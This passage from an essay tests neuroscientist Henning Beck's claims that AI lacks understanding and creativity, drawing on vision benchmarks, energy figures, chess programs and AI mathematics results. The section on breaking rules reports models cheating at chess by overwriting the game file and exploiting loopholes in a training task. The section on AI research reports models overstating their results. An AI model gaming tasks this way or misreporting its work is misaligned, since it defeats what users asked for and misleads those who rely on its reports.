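*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a harder test, found larger gaps. It has 2,876 questions about pictures, each answered correctly by three people working independently. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6 percent within three tries. It solved 83 percent of the questions about fine visual differences but only 27.5 percent of those about counting, and no other model did better at counting.

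Neither score measures how often models fail with everyday pictures, because Kelly and colleagues built their families from questions that at least one model had got wrong at least once, and Su and colleagues removed questions that were too easy for models. A two-year-old couldn't take these tests either, since some questions require reading. Naming a cat stopped being hard for models years ago, but the results support a narrower version of Beck's point, that people are still more reliable at seeing what is in front of them.

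### Twenty watts

Beck also compares how much energy the brain and AI use. He told Munich Re that the brain does all its thinking on 20 watts, whereas AI needs entire data centres, with cooling, to recognise a penguin after 10 million images. Reproducing everything the brain can do, he said, would take "a vast number of nuclear power plants", if it were possible at all.

The figure for the brain is standard. The German science magazine bild der wissenschaft (2019) also gives 20 watts and compares it to a weak light bulb. Over time this adds up to

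20 W × 24 h = 0.48 kWh a day
0.48 kWh × 365 × 20 ≈ 3,500 kWh in 20 years

which is about what a German household of three uses in one year.

Training a large model takes far more energy than running a brain. Meta reported that training the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, took 30.84 million hours of computing on chips rated at 700 watts. At full power, those chips would have used about 21.6 million kWh, not counting cooling and other equipment. That is enough energy to run about 6,200 brains for 20 years. If the comparison is between training one model and educating one person, it strongly favours Beck.

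Answering a question takes far less energy than training a model. In August 2025 Google put the energy for a typical text request to its Gemini apps at 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds, so if someone takes longer to write an equally good reply, their brain alone has used more energy than the data centre. An AI agent that works on a task for hours uses much more than a typical request. Google's figure also leaves out training, but a company trains a model once and then runs many copies, while each person has to be educated separately. Spread over 100 billion answers, a training run like Meta's would add about 0.2 watt-hours to each.

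In his penguin example, Beck mixes up the energy needed to train a network with the energy needed to run it. Training on 10 million images may need a data centre, but the trained network can recognise the next penguin on a phone. Comparing a data centre with one brain is also misleading, because a data centre serves many people. A centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains, but if it serves 50 million people, it uses two watts per user.

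The nuclear power plants make more sense if Beck meant copying the brain neuron by neuron. In 2013 a German and Japanese team simulated a network about one percent the size of a human brain on the K computer in Japan, which drew some 12 megawatts. One second of brain activity took 40 minutes. Scaled up crudely to a whole brain in real time, this gives

12 MW × 100 × 2,400 ≈ 2.9 million MW

or nearly 3,000 large reactors, several times as many as exist. But a machine does not have to simulate neurons to do what people do, just as a pocket calculator does not simulate a person doing sums.

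### Whether AI will overtake people

Beck brought up energy when Munich Re asked him about Elon Musk and Bill Gates, who, the interviewer said, expected AI to overtake the human brain soon. "We shouldn't believe that!" he answered. He granted that a machine more intelligent than a human is conceivable in theory, but said existing technology covered only pattern recognition, a tiny part of thought. He added that hardly any trend in biotechnology is exponential, but this has little bearing on AI, which depends on chips and software. The blurb of Beck's *Irren ist nützlich* goes further and says AI will not achieve creativity even in 100 years.

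Energy use mainly determines what a result costs, not whether a machine can produce it. It can become a real limit, for instance when a robot has to run on a battery or a data centre needs more electricity than the local grid can supply. High energy use would protect people from being overtaken only if it kept machines more expensive than the people they might replace. At 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for Google's typical answer costs less than a hundredth of a cent. Efficiency is also improving quickly. Google said that the energy per request had fallen by a factor of 33 in a year. bild der wissenschaft described teams in Heidelberg and Manchester that were building computers on principles borrowed from the brain, so engineers may be able to copy the brain's efficiency too.

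Beck's own statements make the energy argument largely irrelevant. He told TÜV Nord that there are problems today's computers could not solve even if they became infinitely faster. If so, more power stations would not help either. By 2026, according to Januschewsky, he was saying that AI lowers the cost of intelligent action, while questioning things and creativity remain scarce. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI uses too much energy to compete.

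His claim that AI only recognises patterns in a tiny area of thought has held up less well. Kelly and colleagues' list of recent advances includes a gold-medal performance at the world finals of a programming contest and Levent Alpöge's formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Yet leading models still sometimes miscount coffee mugs. AI has overtaken nearly everyone at some tasks but is still less dependable than a child at others. Energy use doesn't explain either difference.

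## The chess program: rules, understanding and creativity

Machines overtook people at chess long ago, and Beck readily admits it. He told TÜV Nord that he had a chess program on his phone, and that all he noticed when using it was how inferior he was to a simple algorithm. He didn't find this surprising, because he thought a program only has to calculate quickly and without mistakes. What he draws from chess is that computers understand nothing and cannot be creative. His remarks to TÜV Nord and Munich Re add up to the following argument:

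1. A chess program applies rules, and it gives the best answer because it "has previously been told what the best answer is".
2. It does not know what a pawn or a king is, or that chess is a game.
3. Creativity means breaking rules.
4. Computers cannot break rules.
5. So computers cannot be creative, and only people can invent a new form of chess.

The conclusion depends only on statements 3 and 4. Statements 1 and 2 support a different claim, that computers can learn but not understand. Beck said in 2016 that no computer can understand that a chair is more than a seat with four legs and a backrest, that cats are living beings, or that time can't run backwards.

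### How a chess program finds its moves

Even older chess programs mostly calculated their moves. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, generated the possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. It scored the position at the end of each line and chose the move that led to the best score against the strongest defence. It had stored answers only for openings and for endings with few pieces. Nobody could have stored the rest, since chess has more than 10⁴⁴ possible positions. But people wrote the scoring rules, for example that a rook is worth about five pawns, so a good deal of human chess knowledge went into the machine.

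AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in December 2017, did without this knowledge. David Silver and colleagues gave it the rules of chess but no human games and no values for the pieces. It learned by playing against itself:

- A neural network takes in a position and calculates a probability p for each legal move, along with a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
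- A search follows the most promising moves a little further. How often it explores each move gives a better set of probabilities, π.
- The program picks a move using π and carries on until the game ends. The rules then supply the actual result z, which is 1, 0 or −1.
- Training adjusts the connection strengths to reduce the error (z − v)² − Σ π log p, where the sum runs over the legal moves. (The full formula has another small term, which keeps the strengths from growing too large.)

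The first part of the error is large when the forecast was wrong, and the second is large when the network's probabilities differ from what the search found. The first games are close to random. After nine hours and 44 million games of training, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional program. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, so faster calculation can't explain its advantage.

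Beck's first statement is therefore false of AlphaZero. People told it what counts as winning, as they tell every beginner, and it found the good moves itself. He could not have known this in 2016, but the idea was much older. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon reached the level of strong human players in backgammon by playing against itself.

### Whether a program knows what a pawn is

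Researchers can partly test Beck's second statement by looking inside trained networks. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model to predict the next move in lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model received only the names of squares, such as "E3", with no description of the board or the colour of the discs. The researchers then trained a probe, a second small network that predicts what is on each of the 64 squares from the model's internal numbers. The probe was wrong for 1.7 percent of the squares, compared with about a quarter when they applied the same method to an untrained model.

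A probe might find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the model's internal numbers to represent a disc as the other colour. The model then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. In 2024 Adam Karvonen obtained similar results with chess. His model was trained to predict the next character in 16 million game records, and a simple linear formula recovered the contents of about 99 percent of the squares from its internal numbers. The model also estimated how good the players were, because strong and weak players make different moves.

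These models keep track of where each pawn stands and what it can do. That is a large part of what a pawn is, since chess pieces are defined by how they move and capture, so a bottle cap can replace a lost one. But the game records don't show that people play chess for fun or that they mind losing. Today's chatbots can explain this too, and that cats are living beings. Beck could reply that they are only repeating what people have written.

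A tougher test is whether a model's picture of its world remains useful when that world changes. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on directions for taxi rides in New York. It produced valid routes almost every time, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from its answers included streets that do not and could not exist. When they closed one percent of the streets, only 67 percent of the model's routes were valid, whereas a driver who knew the city would have taken a detour. A program can thus have an internal model of its subject that is real but badly flawed. This supports a weaker form of Beck's contrast between "deep learning" and "deep understanding", in which understanding comes in degrees and computers have some of it.

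### Breaking rules

Asked whether computers can be creative, Beck said that "we can rule out creativity here by definition". If creativity means breaking rules, as he defines it, this follows only if computers never break them, and he gives no argument for that. If he also defines a computer as something that never breaks rules, he assumes his conclusion, and nothing a machine produced could count against it.

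The word "rule" changes meaning during Beck's argument. A computer always carries out its program in much the same way that a brain always obeys the laws of physics. Composers can write something original without breaking those laws, so creativity can't require breaking rules of that kind.

A player can ignore the rules of a game, however, and so can a computer. In 2025, Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told language models to beat Stockfish at chess and gave them access to the computer it ran on. In some games, OpenAI's model o1-preview overwrote the file that held the position so that Stockfish was hopelessly lost. Newer models behave similarly. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that, according to OpenAI's own documentation, the model sometimes cheats. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test in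 which models tried to shorten the time it takes to train an image-recognition network. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 improved on the best existing solution and also exploited loopholes in the task.

In Beck's example for Munich Re, a driver has to follow the rules of the road, but someone building a new car has to abandon set ways of thinking. The rules to be broken here are conventions, the things that everyone in a field takes for granted, so by creativity Beck hardly means cheating. Machines have broken conventions too. In March 2016, six months before the TÜV Nord interview, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that commentators first took for a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000, and the move helped it win. In mathematics, an AI recently found an object that could not exist according to an influential 1996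 paper, and Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians now think the paper was wrong. The paper's claim may be one reason why nobody had found the object before.

Much creative work also breaks no rules. The philosopher Margaret Boden defined creativity as the ability to come up with ideas that are new, surprising and valuable. She distinguished combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, exploring what an existing style or theory allows, and transforming the style or theory so that previously impossible ideas become possible. Beck's definition covers only transformation. Yet when Zinn (2025) asked him in *Good ideas are always a little uncomfortable* what happens in a flash of inspiration, he said it was as if the brain were fitting two puzzle pieces together. This describes combination, and Beck's argument does not show that a computer cannot do it.

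### Inventing a new form of chess

Programs were inventing new forms of chess well before Beck said that only people could. In 1992 the computer scientist Barney Pell wrote a program that generated chess-like games by choosing the board, the pieces' moves and the aim of the game at random within limits. He wanted them as tests for game-playing programs, and few people would have enjoyed them. Cameron Browne's program Ludi, from 2007, mixed and altered the rules of existing board games, played the new games against itself and scored them by features such as how long the outcome stayed uncertain. Of its 1,389 new games, 19 were good enough to count as playable. One of them, Yavalath, went on sale in 2009. A player wins it by getting four stones in a row but loses by getting only three.

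Browne decided which features make a game good, so people still set the standard. They also did so in 2020, when the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik and a team from DeepMind examined nine variants of chess, including one without castling. People thought up the rules, and AlphaZero learned each variant from scratch so they could see how it would play. Slashdot's *AI Ruined Chess. Now, It's Making the Game Beautiful Again* includes a description of this as creative exploration "in tandem with humans". This division of labour is sensible for a game people are supposed to enjoy, but it doesn't show that a program could not have proposed the rules.

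Beck also told TÜV Nord that he would not worry until a computer started playing World of Warcraft, an online role-playing game, of its own accord because it was more fun than chess. This condition is about motivation, and a program can be inventive without enjoying anything. Programs can also have a crude substitute for fun. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues trained programs on video games without telling them the score, and instead rewarded them for encountering events they had failed to predict. Many of the programs made good progress, but in a maze with a television on the wall, one stayed in front of the screen and kept changing the channel. The researchers chose this reward, much as evolution gave people their curiosity, but they also chose the games.

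### New mathematics in 2026

Premium Speakers, an agency that offers Beck as a speaker, goes further than he does by claiming that the brain is still the only thing that can generate novel thoughts. Mathematics is a good test of this claim because a proof of an open problem is new by definition and others can check it.

The first big result of 2026 concerns a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Place n points on a plane and count the pairs that are exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than n itself, or more precisely that for any ε > 0 it stays below

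n^(1 + ε)

once n is large enough. In May an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts. By August another internal model had solved ten more open problems, which Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, calls significant. One was about quantum games, in which players who share entangled particles answer a referee's questions without talking to each other. The question was how quickly their chance of winning every game falls when they play many at once. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, writes that he had spent a couple of years on this topic as a graduate student, which led to some of his proudest work.

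In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each variable takes one of k values and each constraint links two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. The conjecture is that for any small ε and δ there is a k for which it is NP-hard, and so almost certainly infeasible for large puzzles, to distinguish puzzles in which some assignment satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints from puzzles in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction δ. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

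Claude's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem followed in December. The blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* describes it in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026). A matrix acting on ordinary three-dimensional space with complex coordinates always maps some line into itself. For decades mathematicians had asked whether something similar holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space: does every bounded linear operator T have a closed subspace M, other than zero and the whole space, with

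T(M) ⊆ M?

The answer is no, and Claude's five-page paper proves this by building an operator that has no such subspace.

By Boden's definition these results are creative, since they are new, they surprised specialists and mathematicians care about the answers. A sceptic can still ask whether a model has merely reassembled ideas from its training data. Aaronson raised this possibility himself in *The QMA Singularity* (2025), after GPT-5 had helped him with a proof. He needed a way to track how close the largest eigenvalue of a matrix E(θ) came to 1, and the model suggested the sum

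Σ 1 / (1 − λᵢ(θ))

over all the eigenvalues λᵢ, which becomes huge when one of them approaches 1. Aaronson thought the model might have seen a similar construction somewhere, but he would have called the idea clever if a student had suggested it. The objection is harder to maintain for the Unique Games Conjecture, where a specialist did not recognise the construction. Human mathematicians also build on what they have read.

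People had posed all these problems, however, and Beck's remark about inventing a new game applies best here. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI saying that the company's model Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures". Brown added that they had tried other major problems without success. Models have since solved more of those, but that does not answer his point about new branches and conjectures.

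### Inventing methods for AI research

Models have done much worse when asked to invent a method rather than prove a statement. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI describes how it asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. They could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. If s₀ is the score at the start and s₁ the score with the human method, a model that reaches s has achieved

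(s − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀)

of the human gain. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results when they wrote them up. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method.

The company Prime Intellect found something similar when it tested research agents without internet access. In earlier experiments the agents had struggled to come up with new ideas, possibly because they concentrated too much on existing proposals. Even offline, none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the best ones used ingredients similar to those in the published literature.

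One likely reason for the contrast is feedback. A mistake in a proof is definite, and software can often find it, whereas a machine learning experiment gives a noisy result that a researcher has to interpret. Prime Intellect's models differed widely in how well they interpreted such results. The comparison is also demanding, because Epoch AI chose a human method that had worked, and most human researchers never invent a fundamentally new method either. Still, 2 percent is a poor result for a model that can do so much else, and it fits Beck's view of computers better than any of the mathematical results do.

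### Beck's advice on working with AI

Beck's practical advice depends less on the chess argument than he suggests. In 2016 he defined intelligence as the efficient use of resources, and said people shouldn't compete with computers on efficiency because "computers can just do it better". He suggested that people leave phone numbers and timetables to machines and use the time for their own strengths, such as developing ideas and dealing with people. This could be good advice even if computers were creative, as long as people remained relatively better at some things.

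Ten years later he was still giving talks on the same theme. DIGITAL X's *Gehirn vs. Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) announced a talk in March 2026 in which he would explain why a toddler beats every deep learning algorithm and which parts of modern life nobody will ever digitise. His November keynote in Vienna was part of the city's Digital Days at the Technical Museum. Stadt Wien's *Digital Days 2026* (2026) described its planned topic as how people can use the particular strengths of their brains in the age of AI.

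The interview Beck gave futurezone beforehand had the headline "AI makes smart people smarter and stupid people stupider". In his reply of 20 November, Januschewsky summarises the interview and says that "smart" and "stupid" refer to how people use AI. Those who use it uncritically become easy to manipulate, while those who question its answers understand more. Beck also said in the interview that questioning and creativity stay scarce, and that whatever becomes cheap no longer earns anyone money. He does not mind whether an idea comes from a person, a machine or both, provided it is "well thought". In 2016, by contrast, he said that computers do not develop new ideas. The mathematics of 2026 suggests that some kinds of creativity are becoming less scarce, so his prediction is safer for questioning than for creativity.

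He also advised people to deliberately let themselves be distracted, because constant concentration makes them uncreative. In 2016 he had recommended spending two hours on one topic without a phone. The two pieces of advice are compatible if the distraction is a walk or cooking, since he told Munich Re that the mind makes new connections during routine activities, especially after working on a problem.

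Januschewsky agrees with much of this but thinks Beck reassures people too early. He cites *Generative AI at Work* (2023), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, which used data on 5,179 customer support workers. About a third of them got an AI assistant that suggested replies, and the rest served as a comparison. The assistant raised the number of problems workers solved per hour by 14 percent on average and by 34 percent for novices and weaker workers, but made little difference to the most experienced. In another experiment, with 758 management consultants, GPT-4 improved the performance of those who had been below average by 43 percent and of those above it by 17 percent. The weaker workers gained most in both studies, which seems to contradict the headline.

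This need not contradict Beck's point about critical use, because neither figure compares critical users with uncritical ones. On a task that the AI was bad at, consultants in the experiment who used it gave wrong answers more often than those who worked without it. Januschewsky also cites a survey of 319 office workers by Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University. Those who trusted AI more said they put less effort into critical thinking, while those who trusted their own abilities more said they checked more. But these answers are self-reported, and the survey cannot show whether the trust or the lack of effort came first.

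Januschewsky concludes that AI makes people's results more similar while their abilities diverge. His first study provides some evidence against this. During an outage of the AI assistant, support workers who had used it still solved problems faster than before they got it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. Writing an essay with ChatGPT may be different. At the MIT Media Lab, 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without help, and the ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity between brain regions. The sample was small, though, and weaker connectivity during one task doesn't establish a lasting loss of ability.

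Beck and Januschewsky also disagree about the story in Plato's *Phaedrus* in which King Thamus warns that writing will make people forgetful. Beck takes it as support for his view that technology has never made people think less and has always brought them more work and new problems. Januschewsky replies that what is true of society may not be true of an individual. Someone who always drives with satellite navigation, for example, gets worse at finding the way home without it. He adds that writing took over the storage of information, whereas a language model can also take over weighing it and drawing conclusions. He therefore wants companies to organise the checking of AI's work rather than rely on each person's attitude, as he thinks Beck does. He notes that since July 2026, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to take measures to promote their staff's AI skills, but not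 to guarantee any particular level.
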